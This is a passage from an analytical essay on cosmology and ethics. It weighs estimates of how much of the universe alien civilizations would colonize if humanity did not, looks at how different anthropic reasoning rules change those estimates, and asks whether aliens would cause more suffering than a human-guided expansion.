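Finnveden finds that probe speed does not change f as long as probes can regain their speed, because two effects cancel. If probes travel twice as fast, other civilizations could have reached us from eight times the volume, so their absence implies that they are about eight times rarer. But each could also reach eight times as much space in the future. If probes cannot regain their speed, fewer civilizations get far enough to matter, and the displaced share falls.

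Timing matters more. If civilizations usually arise early, then the fact that none has arrived is strong evidence that they are rare, and there are few still to come. If they usually arise late, their absence tells us less, and many may be on the way. Finnveden's results for different assumptions, each averaged over many possible densities, show the size of the effect:

| Assumption | Displaced share |
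|---|---|
| Base case | 64% |
| Probes start at 80% of light speed and never regain it | 51% |
| Civilizations take 2–4.55 billion years to arise | 60% |
| Civilizations take 4.55–8 billion years to arise | 73% |
| Civilizations arise early and planets form without a delay | 49% |
| Civilizations arise late and planets form 2 billion years later than in the base case | 81% |

### Planets around red dwarfs

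Finnveden's limit of 8 billion years excludes civilizations that might arise late around red dwarfs, which are small, dim stars that can burn for up to 20 trillion years. According to figures Cook cites, red dwarfs have about fifty times as many rocky planets as brighter stars, including those like the Sun. If those planets can support complex life, civilizations are much more likely to arise on them under the T^n rule. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth has a million times the chance of producing a civilization.

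It is not known whether planets orbiting red dwarfs are habitable. Such a planet must orbit close to its star to have liquid water, and it would probably keep one side permanently facing the star and be exposed to harmful stellar flares. Hanson and colleagues reply that advanced life might develop very differently than it did on Earth, and that ocean worlds would avoid most of these problems. If these planets are habitable, humanity seems to have appeared surprisingly early, which is the basis of their argument that grabby civilizations exist.

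The effect of red dwarf civilizations on f depends on how late a civilization can arise and still be counted. By about 150 billion years after the Big Bang, civilizations will no longer be able to travel between groups of galaxies, but a red dwarf civilization that arose later in a group within Earth's reach could still take over that group. Neither Finnveden nor Cook counts such cases, since Finnveden's simulation ends at about 60 billion years and Cook treats all expansion as finished by 200 billion. If nearly every group eventually produced a red dwarf civilization, f would approach 1 in the very long run, even if the universe looked empty for the first 100 billion years.

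### Civilizations that never expand

Many civilizations might never leave their own planetary system, perhaps because they die out first. Writers on the Fermi observation call an obstacle that stops them a late filter, as opposed to an early one such as the difficulty of life getting started. Civilizations that stay take a negligible amount of space, so only those that expand count towards λ. If nothing else changes, a filter that stops nine civilizations in ten reduces λ by 90%.

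Finnveden argues that the Fermi observation limits only the number of expanding civilizations. If a smaller fraction of civilizations expand, there can be more of them in total without any having reached us. Cook's two worlds fit this pattern. Only about 2.5% of civilizations like ours become grabby in the crowded world, compared with about 90% in the sparser one. Dividing the number of grabby civilizations by these fractions gives about 280,000 civilizations per observable-universe volume in the crowded world and only about 170 in the sparser one. The crowded world has far more colonizers despite its harsher filter. The Fermi observation allows a harsh filter to go with many civilizations but doesn't require it, so whether we should expect this combination depends on how we reason from our own existence.

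If the filter is so harsh that nobody expands, f is 0. But Earth would almost certainly not expand either, so V is close to 0 and the comparison matters little. Finnveden leaves out such worlds for this reason.

It is also hard to lower f by supposing that aliens prefer to stay at home. Moore (2022), reviewing the paper by Hanson and colleagues under the same title, objects that such explanations require all aliens to have the same motives, whereas a single civilization with the urge to expand could fill a galaxy in tens of millions of years. The requirement for f is a little stronger, since such a civilization must be within reach of each region that Earth would have claimed.

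### Aliens who are present but unseen

The Fermi observation limits the density of other colonizers only if we would notice them. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that conspicuous species may tend to get wiped out, leaving the discreet ones, or that intelligent species may fear this and keep quiet whether or not the danger is real. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) adds the possibility that AI-run industry spreads between stars without harvesting energy on the scale of whole galaxies. The empty sky would then be good evidence against conspicuous galactic civilizations but much weaker evidence against expansion in general.

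Existing searches do not rule out grabby civilizations whose light has already reached us. Cook cites an infrared survey of 100,000 galaxies that found no civilization using more than 85% of its galaxy's starlight, but a civilization using half would have fallen below that threshold. He therefore does his calculations twice, once assuming that no grabby civilization's light has reached us and once assuming only that we do not live inside territory that one controls.

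If quiet colonizers exist at a distance, f is higher than observations of the sky suggest. *Silent cosmic rulers* (Vinding, 2024) describes aliens who expand widely without visibly changing what they hold, and who let new civilizations emerge but stop them from becoming rivals. Vinding argues that people dismiss this picture too easily, not that it is the most plausible one. If such aliens were already here, Earth could not claim much space whatever it did, so V would be close to 0 and f would hardly matter. The comparison therefore changes most if aliens are quiet, numerous and still far away.

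### A second civilization on Earth

A successor to humanity could also evolve on Earth and colonize space. Riché's figure of one to two billion more habitable years is an upper range; Hanson and colleagues use about 1.1 billion years for complex life. Riché thinks evolution plausibly tends towards greater intelligence, which would make such a successor more likely.

The theory of hard steps gives a reason to doubt that another intelligent species would evolve on Earth to succeed humans. By definition, a hard step takes much longer on average than a planet stays habitable, so Earth would be unlikely to repeat even one in a billion years. According to Moore, Carter listed six hard steps: the origin of life, bacteria, complex cells, sex, many-celled animals and intelligence. A successor is improbable if intelligence is a hard step. If it is not, and a disaster killed humans but spared other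 mammals, there might be time for several attempts. If a disaster destroyed all complex life, evolution would also have to repeat earlier steps. An unaligned AI that killed humanity but stayed on Earth might prevent any successor.

Finnveden's figures for early and late starts imply that each billion years of delay reduces the reachable volume by about a sixth, and Cook's estimate of the loss per century implies slightly more. Suppose there is a one in four chance that a successor would arise and expand, and that it would claim 80% of the space humanity would have claimed. This would raise f from 0 to 0.20 in a universe without aliens, and from 0.64 to 0.71 at Finnveden's estimate. In a crowded universe it would make almost no difference. A successor therefore matters most where aliens are rare, which is also where Earth has the most space to gain.

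### What is left when others arrive

Other civilizations that reach a galaxy later than Earth would have will find less fuel left there, because stars burn fuel whether or not anyone uses it. Riché uses Cook's results to guess that this delay could be anywhere from zero to 40 billion years or more. It would be close to zero at the border between Earth's territory and another civilization's, and longest in the regions that others reach last.

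He then estimates how much would decay in the meantime, in three steps:

- He gives a 50% chance that the resources which matter most are dark energy, dark matter or loose hydrogen and helium. He expects these to decay slowly or not at all.
- He assigns another 20% to cases where Earth produces a successor, which would keep the delay short.
- In the remaining 30%, starlight matters most and the delay is long. He puts the loss here at about 20%.

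Multiplying 0.3 by 0.2 gives an average loss of 6%, which would reduce his 84% for the displaced share to 79%.

Riché calls these guesses speculative, and each part of the calculation is open to challenge. Nobody knows how to run anything on dark energy or dark matter. The 20% loss is roughly his figure for orange dwarfs, which are somewhat smaller than the Sun and can burn for tens of billions of years, but he estimates that they hold only about a quarter of the mass in stars. Many larger stars would burn out before even Earth's probes arrived, so their loss would not count against the latecomers, but the larger stars close to Earth would lose much more than 20%. He also notes that if we give more weight to futures with more resources, the slowly decaying resources dominate and the adjustment shrinks. Someone sure that starlight is what matters and that Earth would have no successor would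 apply the full 20% and get a displaced share of about 67%.

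## How should worlds with many civilizations be weighed against worlds with few?

Any single estimate of the displaced share is an average over worlds with many civilizations and worlds with few, and astronomy and biology provide little evidence about which kind is more likely. We also know that we exist and that nobody has reached us, which is further evidence. Theorists of anthropic reasoning disagree about how much weight to give our existence, and the resulting averages range from below 1% to 90%.

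### Two worlds and three rules

Imagine a finite region of space much larger than the part we can see. In the sparse world, 10 civilizations exactly like ours arise there, and in the crowded world, 1,000 do. Suppose that the evidence apart from our own existence favours neither world, so each has a probability of 50%.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were randomly chosen from the observers who actually exist in some class. If that class is everyone in civilizations like ours, then in both worlds every member lives on a planet like Earth. Finding yourself on one is therefore no evidence about which world you are in, and the probabilities stay at 50%.

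Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. The crowded world has 100 times as many such observers as the sparse one, so if the two started out equally likely, the crowded world becomes 100 times as likely, with a probability of about 99%.

Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT) leaves the probabilities at 50% but treats a choice as made for all one's exact copies at once. If 1,000 civilizations think exactly as we do, they will all choose as we do, so our choice has 1,000 times the effect it would have alone, compared with only 10 times in the sparse world.

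A bet shows how the rules differ in practice. Suppose each civilization can take an action that produces 1 unit of good if the world is crowded and 10 units of harm if it is sparse.

- Someone who uses SSA and counts only their own action expects 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5, and declines.
- Someone who uses SIA expects 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = +0.89, and goes ahead.
- Someone who uses ADT and adds up the effects of all the copies expects 0.5 × 1,000 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 × 10 = +450, and also goes ahead.

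SIA and ADT lead to the same choice because both multiply each world's prior probability by its number of copies. Finnveden, who prefers ADT, cites Armstrong for the result that the two always agree in such cases for total consequentialists, who judge an outcome by the sum of the good and bad in it. Someone who cares about the average instead would divide by the number of copies, get −4.5 again, and choose as the SSA user does. A person who wants to minimize total suffering still counts as a total consequentialist here, because the agreement depends on adding things up, whether they are good or bad.

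Using SIA and ADT together is a mistake because it counts the copies twice, giving the crowded world 10,000 times the weight of the sparse one instead of 100 times.

All three rules have drawbacks. The best-known objection to SIA is Nick Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher". If physicists had two equally good theories, one of which implied a trillion times as many observers, a philosopher using SIA could favor that theory by a trillion to one before anyone ran an experiment. SSA avoids this, but its results depend on which class of observers one uses, and there is no agreed way to choose it. With ADT, a world's weight depends on one's values, and a total consequentialist will still bet as the presumptuous philosopher would.

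### Adding the empty sky

So far, more civilizations have always meant more weight under SIA, but the Fermi observation limits this. Suppose we add a packed world with 100,000 civilizations, and that the average number of earlier civilizations that could have reached any given planet by now is 0.001 in the sparse world, 0.1 in the crowded one and 10 in the packed one. If that average is λ, the chance that none has come is e^(−λ). In the packed world this is about 1 in 22,000, so only four or five of the 100,000 civilizations would find themselves undisturbed, as we do.

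| World | Civilizations | Undisturbed civilizations | Probability under SSA | Probability under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 10 | 10 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| Crowded | 1,000 | 905 | 47.5% | 98.4% |
| Packed | 100,000 | 4.5 | 0.002% | 0.5% |

Each world has a prior probability of one third, and the reference class for SSA is everyone in the civilizations that arise. The weights under ADT are the same as the probabilities under SIA.

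Both rules count against packed worlds, but for different reasons. Under SSA, a world's weight depends on the fraction of its civilizations that see what we see, which is nearly 1 in any world with few enough civilizations. The evidence therefore rules out packed worlds but hardly distinguishes a sparse world from an almost lifeless one. Under SIA, the weight depends on the number of civilizations that see what we see. This number is proportional to λe^(−λ), which is largest at λ = 1, where on average one civilization could already have reached us. If every order of magnitude of density is equally likely to start with, SIA therefore favours worlds with about that density. This is why Finnveden could get a fairly specific estimate from such a vague starting point.

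The limit is looser if colonizers are as hard to see as *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* supposes. If aliens travel at high speeds, such as 80% of the speed of light, Finnveden's displaced share is about the same whether or not we would see them before they reach us. If they travel at 50%, the share falls from 64% to 56% when we would see them coming.

### From weights to a displaced share

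For the net-effect formula, we must also multiply these weights by the space Earth would claim in each world. Suppose Earth would claim 100 units in the sparse world, 1 of which others would otherwise have taken. In the crowded world it would claim 20 units, 16 of which others would otherwise have taken, and in the packed world it would get almost nothing. If copies count, the displaced share averages 76%, because the crowded world's many copies outweigh its smaller territories. If only our own choice counts and we use SSA, it averages 13%.

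Finnveden's calculation does the same with a continuous range of densities. In it, Earth's average share is 5% of the reachable universe. Other civilizations would eventually have taken 64% of that share (about 3% of the reachable universe), and the other 36% (about 2%) would have stayed empty.

The same anthropic reasoning gives unequal weights to the alternative assumptions behind Finnveden's range of roughly 50% to 80%. Worlds in which planets form late produce more civilizations at our date, each with more space. Finnveden gives the case with late planets and late civilizations about 7.5 times the weight of his base case, and the base case about 6 times the weight of the case where both come early. With equal priors, these weights would raise the average from 64% to about 78%. He leaves open whether the astronomical evidence against late planet formation is strong enough to cancel this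 effect.

One commenter on Finnveden's post doubted the exact numbers but accepted their rough size, and noted that on a total view, much of what is at stake could still lie in worlds where Earth hardly overlaps with aliens. Finnveden replied that he had little confidence in his estimate of how often planets produce civilizations, but much more confidence that the displaced share is between 30% and 95%. The share varies less because many of the arbitrary assumptions cancel out in his simulation.

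### If our existence tells us nothing special

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord instead started from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of communicating civilizations in our galaxy by multiplying factors such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of planets on which life begins. They gave each factor a range wide enough to reflect what scientists do not know, rather than a single best guess, and sampled many random combinations of values. They drew no special conclusion from our existence, which Finnveden notes is what SSA would imply in a large finite universe.

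Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, report a 52% probability that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% probability that we are alone in the observable universe. The Fermi observation raises both figures. The very wide range of estimates for how easily life begins strongly affects these results. A few optimistic combinations of parameter values can produce a high average number of civilizations even though a large share of combinations produce none.

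Baak and Snoek think our own existence is evidence about how easily life begins. Brandon Carter made the usual argument against this view, which is that we could only find ourselves on a planet where life began, so finding life here is no evidence of how easily it begins. Baak and Snoek follow Daniel Whitmire in rejecting that argument. If a coin has landed heads ten times, you judge whether it is fair by how likely that result was before the tosses, even though it is now certain.

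They apply this to the whole observable universe. If a model predicts n civilizations on average, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−n). That chance is 5% when n is 0.051, so they discard every combination of factors that predicts a smaller n. In their rerun of the 2018 exercise, this reduces the share of combinations that predict less than one civilization in the observable universe from 26% to 2.4%.

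The remaining 97.6% is the share of the surviving combinations that predict more than one civilization on average, not the probability that anyone else exists. If the predicted average is exactly 1, the probability that others exist, given that we do, is 42%. Baak and Snoek leave out the Fermi observation, which would lower the probability of others.

Baak and Snoek's conclusion also depends on treating the observable universe as the site of the experiment. If the whole universe is a million times larger, the same reasoning gives a limit a million times lower, and many of the lonely combinations remain possible. If the experiment is Earth alone, as Whitmire's argument seems to suggest, the update becomes much stronger. Finnveden points out that SIA treats our existence exactly like the discovery of life on one particular planet. Baak and Snoek therefore fall somewhere between SSA and SIA,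 depending on where our horizon happens to be.

### The argument from human earliness

Hanson and colleagues argue for a crowded universe without using SIA. They note that about 95% of stars will outlive the Sun. Hard steps strongly favour planets that stay habitable for longer, so if these stars have habitable planets, nearly all civilizations should appear around them, far in the future. With six hard steps, we would be among the earliest 11% even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years. If some stay habitable for over a trillion years, we would be among the earliest 1% under nearly all of their assumptions.

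They explain our apparent earliness with a deadline. If grabby civilizations fill space within the next few billion years, no new civilization can arise independently after that. The late civilizations that made us look early then never exist, and our date is ordinary among those that do. They assume that our date is a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilizations begin. They argue that this works even if our descendants never expand, just as you could estimate a planet's gravity, without ever jumping, from how high you could jump. If they are right, the displaced share is high even for people who reject SIA.

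In a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tristan Cook could not reproduce this result. He uses SSA with the reference class he thinks Hanson and colleagues use implicitly, observers in civilizations that have not yet expanded, and concludes that we are probably alone. He also suggests that their argument may contain an error.

Humans look very early only if there are many hard steps and long-lived planets are habitable. Hanson and colleagues infer the number of hard steps from Earth's history, which in effect compares Earth with other planets that stay habitable for about 5 billion years. They then judge how early we are by comparing us with civilizations on all planets. Cook argues that if we use the wider comparison throughout, our early date is evidence that one of the two premises is false. If we use the narrower comparison throughout, our date is not very puzzling, because star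 formation is ending and all life on such planets will appear within about 50 billion years.

Someone who applies SSA consistently can therefore explain our date without a deadline, by supposing that planets around red dwarfs are uninhabitable. How far they should prefer this explanation depends on their prior beliefs. In one test, Cook used a prior that centred the longest habitable lifetime of any planet on about 500 billion years and gave only a 0.3% chance that it was below 10 billion. The update raised that chance to 55% and still left a 58% credence that we are alone. If one were certain that planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life, SSA would favour other grabby civilizations. Evidence that red dwarf planets are habitable would therefore shift the SSA user's average a good deal, while the SIA user expects other civilizations either way.

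Barta's draft essay *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox* (2023) makes a simpler objection. If grabby civilizations will fill the universe, presumably most observers will live in them, so a random observer should expect to be a grabby alien, but we are not. Hanson and colleagues avoid this by leaving such observers out of the reference class, but someone could equally leave out observers around red dwarfs, in which case humanity would no longer seem early.

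Barta considers several possibilities that would save the argument for crowded space, including that colonizers might have very few observers among them or might be machines without consciousness. But colonizers without feelings would cause no suffering, at least among themselves. Their value per unit of space, u_A, would be close to zero, so a high displaced share would hardly affect a comparison of suffering.

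### How far apart the estimates are

Cook used three priors to calculate how confident one should be that we are alone in the observable universe. The balanced prior gives about a 50% chance that fewer than one civilization arises, on average, in a volume the size of the observable universe. The other two assume that evolving a civilization is easier or harder.

| Rule | Civilizations easier to evolve | Balanced | Harder to evolve |
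|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| ADT, total utilitarian | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| ADT, average utilitarian | 70% | 89% | 94% |
| SSA, all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| SSA, only observers in civilizations that have not expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |

Changing the starting point moves the lower three rows by about 25 percentage points, while changing the rule can move the result from under 0.1% to 95%. The ADT figures are decision weights, because ADT does not change the probabilities.

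SIA and ADT with a total view give slightly different pictures of the crowded world. A harsher late filter leaves room for more civilizations like ours, so SIA favours, by a factor of 100, a world where 1% of civilizations expand over one where all of them do. This is known as the SIA Doomsday argument, after work by Katja Grace. Cook's version of ADT counts only copies that go on to expand, because the others have no influence over who colonizes space, so the factor of 100 disappears. As a result, the world in which our observations are most likely had many civilizations that never expand, while the one that mattered most for decisions had few.

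Riché (2025) turned these results into displaced shares. The table gives his figures with worlds weighted by the space Earth would claim:

| Whose choices count | Based on Finnveden | Based on Cook |
|---|---|---|
| Only our own | at most 1% | at most 50% |
| Our exact copies' as well | 64% | 84% |
| Those of less exact copies, or of everyone who shapes an expanding civilization | probably above 64% | probably above 84% |

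The 84% is approximate. Riché estimated this average by measuring areas in pixels on a plot of the distribution in Cook's report, and an estimate by eye gave about 82%. The measurement error is small compared with the gap between the two models. A larger problem is that the plot's vertical axis is labeled "cumulative probability" but shows decision weight under ADT with a total view. So 84% is neither the chance that aliens will come nor the average that someone using SSA should expect. If worlds are weighted by the number of copies alone, Riché's estimate of the share rises to 90%, because crowded worlds where each civilization gets little space then count for more.

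The figures in the top row are upper limits. Riché estimates how much of the prior weight lies on worlds with fewer than about three expanding civilizations in a region the size of the reachable universe, and treats this as the minimum share of space that would stay empty without Earth. The estimate is 50% on Cook's prior and 99% on Finnveden's, which leaves at most 50% and 1% for other civilizations. Finnveden deliberately chose a pessimistic prior for the origin of life to show that his conclusion held even then, so the 1% limit should not be taken as anyone's best guess.

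### Can causal decision theorists ignore the copies?

Riché associates the top row of his table with causal decision theory, under which you should count only what your own act causes. Evidential decision theory also counts what you can infer from your act about the choices of others who think as you do. He concludes that people who accept causal decision theory can mostly ignore other colonizers.

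This holds for only some of them. Causal decision theory is about what to do and SIA is about what to believe, so a person can accept both. A causal theorist who accepts SIA already thinks the crowded world is about 100 times as likely as the sparse one, and should use averages close to those in the second row. The top row suits causal theorists who accept SSA or make no anthropic update.

For someone unsure about decision theory, Riché suggests a wager. Suppose you give 10% credence to the view that copies count and there are 1,000 of them. Weighted by your credence, the stakes under that view are 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, compared with 0.9 under the view that only your own act counts. With astronomically many copies, the first view would dominate even if you gave it only a tiny credence. Riché admits that this argument is not fully rigorous. I would not rely on it much, because it assumes that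 the two theories measure stakes on a common scale, and if it works, any theory that posits enough copies could determine our decisions.

### Do the copies exist, and what if space is infinite?

The observable universe is almost certainly too small to contain an exact copy of anyone. Cook cites the physicist Max Tegmark's estimate that the nearest identical copy of you is about 10^(10^29) metres away, if the universe extends that far with roughly the same contents everywhere, while the observable universe is only about 10^27 metres across. Riché cites a 2011 estimate that the whole universe is at least 250 times as large as the Hubble sphere, a region smaller than the observable universe. That minimum is consistent with an infinite universe but is far too small to guarantee copies. Riché adds that copies probably do not exist if the universe is finite and its initial conditions could vary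 continuously.

A civilization that reasons nearly as we do might also choose nearly as we do, even if it is not an exact copy of ours. Cook leaves these civilizations out because including them would not change the relative weights if they added the same proportion in every world, but that proportion might vary between worlds. In a comment on Finnveden's post, Armstrong pointed out that SIA does not count against theories in which only worlds almost identical to Earth are inhabited, because their inhabitants would be very like us. ADT with a total view gives more weight to theories in which life takes many forms, because beings who evolved differently may still reason as we do.

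An infinite universe would guarantee copies, but the sum that total consequentialism requires may then be infinite whatever anyone does, which would make every choice equally good. Finnveden knows of no anthropic theory that clearly works in the infinite case, and extrapolates from large finite universes, hoping someone will justify this later. Cook notes that some proposed solutions give up on maximizing a total and may look more like an average view. If one of these is right, an infinite universe would still contain copies, but there would be no reason to multiply by their number, and the weights would move towards the lower rows of Cook's table.

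This weighting is the weakest point in the case for a high displaced share. The figures of 64% and 84% depend on two assumptions: that the universe is large enough to contain many copies of us, and that value adds up across all of them. People who accept both assumptions, or who accept SIA as a theory of probability, have good reason to expect other civilizations to take most of the space. For everyone else, a displaced share below 50% is easier to defend.

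### If we stay at home, will the others stay too?

Counting correlated choices raises a difficulty that doesn't arise with exact copies. A copy 10^(10^29) metres away will never compete for our galaxies. It faces the same question in its own region, where its neighbours are not copies of us. So if we and all our copies decide not to expand, our neighbours and theirs still will, and the displaced share is unchanged.

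This no longer holds if the correlation extends to the neighbours themselves, so that our staying home is evidence that they will stay home too. Tomasik thought this effect was probably weak.

Riché gives a reason to expect our decisions to correlate strongly with those of other civilizations. Regular patterns govern much of human behaviour and shape our values, and similar patterns might govern the small groups who decide what any civilization will do with space. He thinks these groups outnumber our exact copies by so much that even a slight correlation with them could matter more than our effect through the copies. He concludes that worlds with many civilizations deserve still more weight and that the displaced share is above 84%.

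But the same premise also lowers the share within each crowded world, because some of the civilizations that would have replaced us stay home when we do. Riché defines a separate measure for what a group of correlated civilizations should do together, and notes that it equals the measure for Earth alone when only exact copies count. He gives no values for stronger correlation, so we can't tell from his table which effect is larger.

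The formula from the previous section, 1 − e^(−λ), roughly estimates the share that other civilizations take, where λ is the average number of civilizations that would reach a point after Earth would have. If each of these civilizations has probability r of staying at home because the reasoning that kept us at home also persuades it, the share becomes 1 − e^(−λ(1 − r)).

| Average number of later arrivals (λ) | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
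|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 59% | 39% | 10% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% | 92% | 39% |

In a crowded region, even a 50% chance that each neighbour makes the same choice as us hardly matters, because one exception is enough to take the space. In Tomasik's example, other colonizers do twice as much harm as humans, so human expansion is better only if the displaced share is above 50%. A correlation of 0.5 would reverse that conclusion in the upper row but not in the lower one.

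There are also reasons to think r is small for the choice that suffering-focused people care about. A civilization that reasons exactly as we do but has different values may correctly conclude that it should expand. Our methods of deciding would then correlate, but our decisions could still differ. If humanity stayed home out of concern about suffering, this would mainly be evidence about civilizations that share that concern and can keep everyone on their planet from expanding.

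The correlation would also depend on why Earth did not colonize space. An extinction that nobody chose, such as one from a natural pandemic, would not be evidence about other civilizations' decisions, though it might be evidence that civilizations like ours are fragile. If we instead chose to spend less on preventing extinction, others in our position might make the same choice.

Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) argues that if agents with different goals reason alike, each has a reason to give some weight to the others' goals, because doing so is evidence that the others are doing the same. Agents who can never meet or communicate could then gain much as they would from a trade. Applied to space, this reasoning would favour compromise over abstention. Civilizations that want to expand would do so while avoiding the outcomes that suffering-focused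 agents consider worst, and those agents would not try to stop them. This would require a strong correlation between civilizations with very different values, and nobody has measured how strong the correlation is even between two human groups facing the same choice.

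## Would alien civilizations cause more suffering than a human-guided one?

If the displaced share is 50%, a human-guided expansion reduces total suffering only if aliens would cause more than twice as much of it per unit of space. At a share of 84%, the threshold falls to about 1.2 times as much. Nobody has observed an alien civilization, so people estimate how much suffering one would cause by reasoning from humans, other animals on Earth, or general principles of evolution and competition. They disagree about how far any of these apply to aliens.

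More compassionate colonizers would try harder to prevent suffering, but the amount of suffering also depends on the kinds of minds they build. A compassionate civilization that filled space with sensitive minds could cause more suffering than a callous one that built mostly unfeeling machines.

### The case that humans are kinder than average

Tomasik thinks humans are probably more empathetic than the average civilization, partly because we seem much more empathetic than the average animal on Earth. He attributes this difference partly to parental impulses and partly to trade. Parents with helpless young have to notice and respond to distress, and the same response can extend to strangers and pets. People who trade have a reason to keep their partners alive and friendly.

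This argument compares humans with animals, but the other colonizers would be civilizations. Tomasik concedes that some of the same factors would presumably be present in any technologically advanced species. A species probably could not build spacecraft without teaching its young, or run an industrial economy without some kind of exchange. If parental care and trade made humans kind, they have probably made other such species kind too. Humans could still be kinder than the average civilization, but comparing us with lizards doesn't show by how much.

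His other reason is that we will generally agree with our own society's morals more than with those of a random other society, because our upbringing and biology incline us towards them. Aliens could say the same about themselves, so this is no evidence that an impartial judge would find humans kinder. It still matters to someone choosing by their own values, since a civilization that shares those values is more likely to do what they want.

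Who colonizes space matters less to suffering-focused people, because most humans do not share their priorities. Tomasik observes that humans typically want to promote life and consciousness, and infers that suffering-focused values are on the losing side.

Our treatment of animals also suggests that human kindness has limits. According to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, there are three to four times as many farmed land animals as people, and 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, where their lives are probably not worth living. They think animal farming will more likely than not shrink substantially or stop, but they note that meat consumption per person has grown for more than fifty years. Farmed animals cannot trade or retaliate, and neither could the simulated animals and software that might experience most of the suffering in settled space. Trade therefore gives nobody a reason to care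 about them, though parental feeling might if it extends to them.

### Values that depend on being human

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue from reflected preferences, meaning what a person would want after idealized reflection, perhaps with far more knowledge and time to think. They try to avoid relying on claims about alien compassion, about which they say "we can only guess". They assume that reflected preferences depend on some aspects of being human, such as human culture or the structure of the human brain. Future humans would share those aspects and aliens would not, so what future humans want should overlap more with our reflected preferences. Since future agents will have powerful tools for getting what they want, a human civilization should also build more of what we would want on reflection.

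Several readers of an early draft objected that they expected the preferences they would hold after reflection not to depend on anything specifically human. If morality resembles mathematics, aliens could work it out as well as we could. A possible reply is that even a modest doubt about this favours humans. Suppose there is an 80% chance that every reflective civilization ends up with the same values and a 20% chance that ours depend on being human. It makes no difference who colonizes space in the first case, and humans are better in the second, so humans are better on average. But the advantage is only a fifth of what it would be if our values certainly depended on being human, and it would disappear if aliens were sufficiently more likely than humans to reach the right values.

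Tomasik doubts that there is a moral truth to find, or that finding it would help. Many brilliant people know how much suffering meat production causes and eat meat anyway. Superintelligent beings from any planet could know all about suffering and be just as unmoved.

Some people expect much less of aliens. A comment on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, summarizes the view of the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. On this view, whether and how humans became kind depended on many accidents, so aliens are unlikely to have followed a similar route. The commenter puts the chance that aliens are nice at perhaps 5%, and the chance for AI systems produced by machine learning at roughly zero.

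This is one person's interpretation of someone else's argument, and the 5% is only a rough illustration. Even if it were right, we would still not know how much suffering the other 95% would cause. Most of those civilizations might be indifferent to suffering without being cruel, and then the amount of suffering would depend on whether the things they built for other purposes could feel anything.

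### Minds like ours may suffer more

Tomasik thinks alien civilizations could instead cause less suffering than a human-guided one. Post-humans would tend to simulate minds similar to their own. They might simulate wildlife, laboratory animals for science, and digital pets for company. Aliens might run just as many simulations, but of creatures built differently, which would be less likely to feel pain as we understand it.

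"Less likely to feel pain" could mean that fewer alien minds would be conscious at all. But Tomasik himself thinks it moderately likely that intelligent civilizations generally evolve consciousness, because it seems to have arisen convergently among animals on Earth and seems useful for planning, manipulating images and modelling oneself. He adds that he may just be failing to imagine intelligence without it.

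The other reading is that alien minds would have states that are bad for them but we would not recognize or care about. Alien colonization would then score better on our measure without being better for anyone living in it. People who think suffering matters regardless of how strange the sufferer is should give this reading no weight.

The effect of similarity does not depend on humans being unkind. A derivation in a footnote to Brauner and Grosse-Holz's article makes it possible to separate the two. Let V and D be the happiness and the suffering that human colonization would produce. They assume that a non-human civilization would have a worse ratio of happiness to suffering, r times the human one, with r between 0 and 1. They also assume that it would produce a smaller total of the two, a times the human total, with a between 0 and 1. In this setup r captures how much less the aliens care,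 and a captures how much less of what they make counts as happiness or suffering at all. Alien suffering is then

a(V + D) / (rV/D + 1).

As an illustration, suppose a pessimist expects human colonization to produce 4 units of happiness and 6 of suffering. Suppose also that aliens would take all of the same space, with a ratio of happiness to suffering half as good (r = 0.5).

| | Happiness | Suffering | Net |
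|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Aliens, a = 1 | 2.5 | 7.5 | −5 |
| Aliens, a = 0.8 | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| Aliens, a = 0.6 | 1.5 | 4.5 | −3 |
| Aliens, a = 0.4 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Aliens, a = 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |

The aliens are equally callous in every row, but they cause less suffering than the humans once a falls below 0.8. Below 0.4, even someone who counts happiness and suffering equally prefers alien colonization. At a = 0.6, that person prefers the humans, while someone who cares only about suffering prefers the aliens. The suffering-focused person switches at a higher value of a because aliens who make fewer minds that can feel also make fewer happy ones, which only the other person counts as a loss.

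Brauner and Grosse-Holz think alien futures would probably contain less of both, which would put a below 1. Their conclusion that pessimists should become less negative about preventing extinction holds even then, because a pessimist still considers alien colonization worse than empty space. But it does not follow that a pessimist should prefer humans to aliens. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also assume that pessimists and optimists would rank a set of futures in the same order, though they say this may not hold. In the row for a = 0.6, two moral views rank the same futures differently.

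Resemblance to humans could also make a civilization more likely to cause suffering deliberately. In another footnote, Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that minds designed for intense experience might produce it orders of magnitude more efficiently than minds designed as tools. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and only a fraction of that goes to conscious experience, let alone peak experience. If minds designed for intense experience were a thousand times as efficient, someone who devoted 0.1% of all resources to making them suffer would cause about as much suffering as if all other resources ran suffering tools. Beings with no concept of our kind of suffering would not set out to create it, but humans sometimes want others to suffer, as punishment or for pleasure.

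Some restraints would limit this suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that future agents will put about 40 times as many resources into goals in line with ours as into goals opposed to them. They also expect that if 5% of a society wants to torment some group and 95% objects, laws will usually keep the share who do it below 5%. These are guesses about averages, and the harm from a small failure of restraint could outweigh the good from a lot of ordinary human kindness.

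### The case that civilizations are much alike

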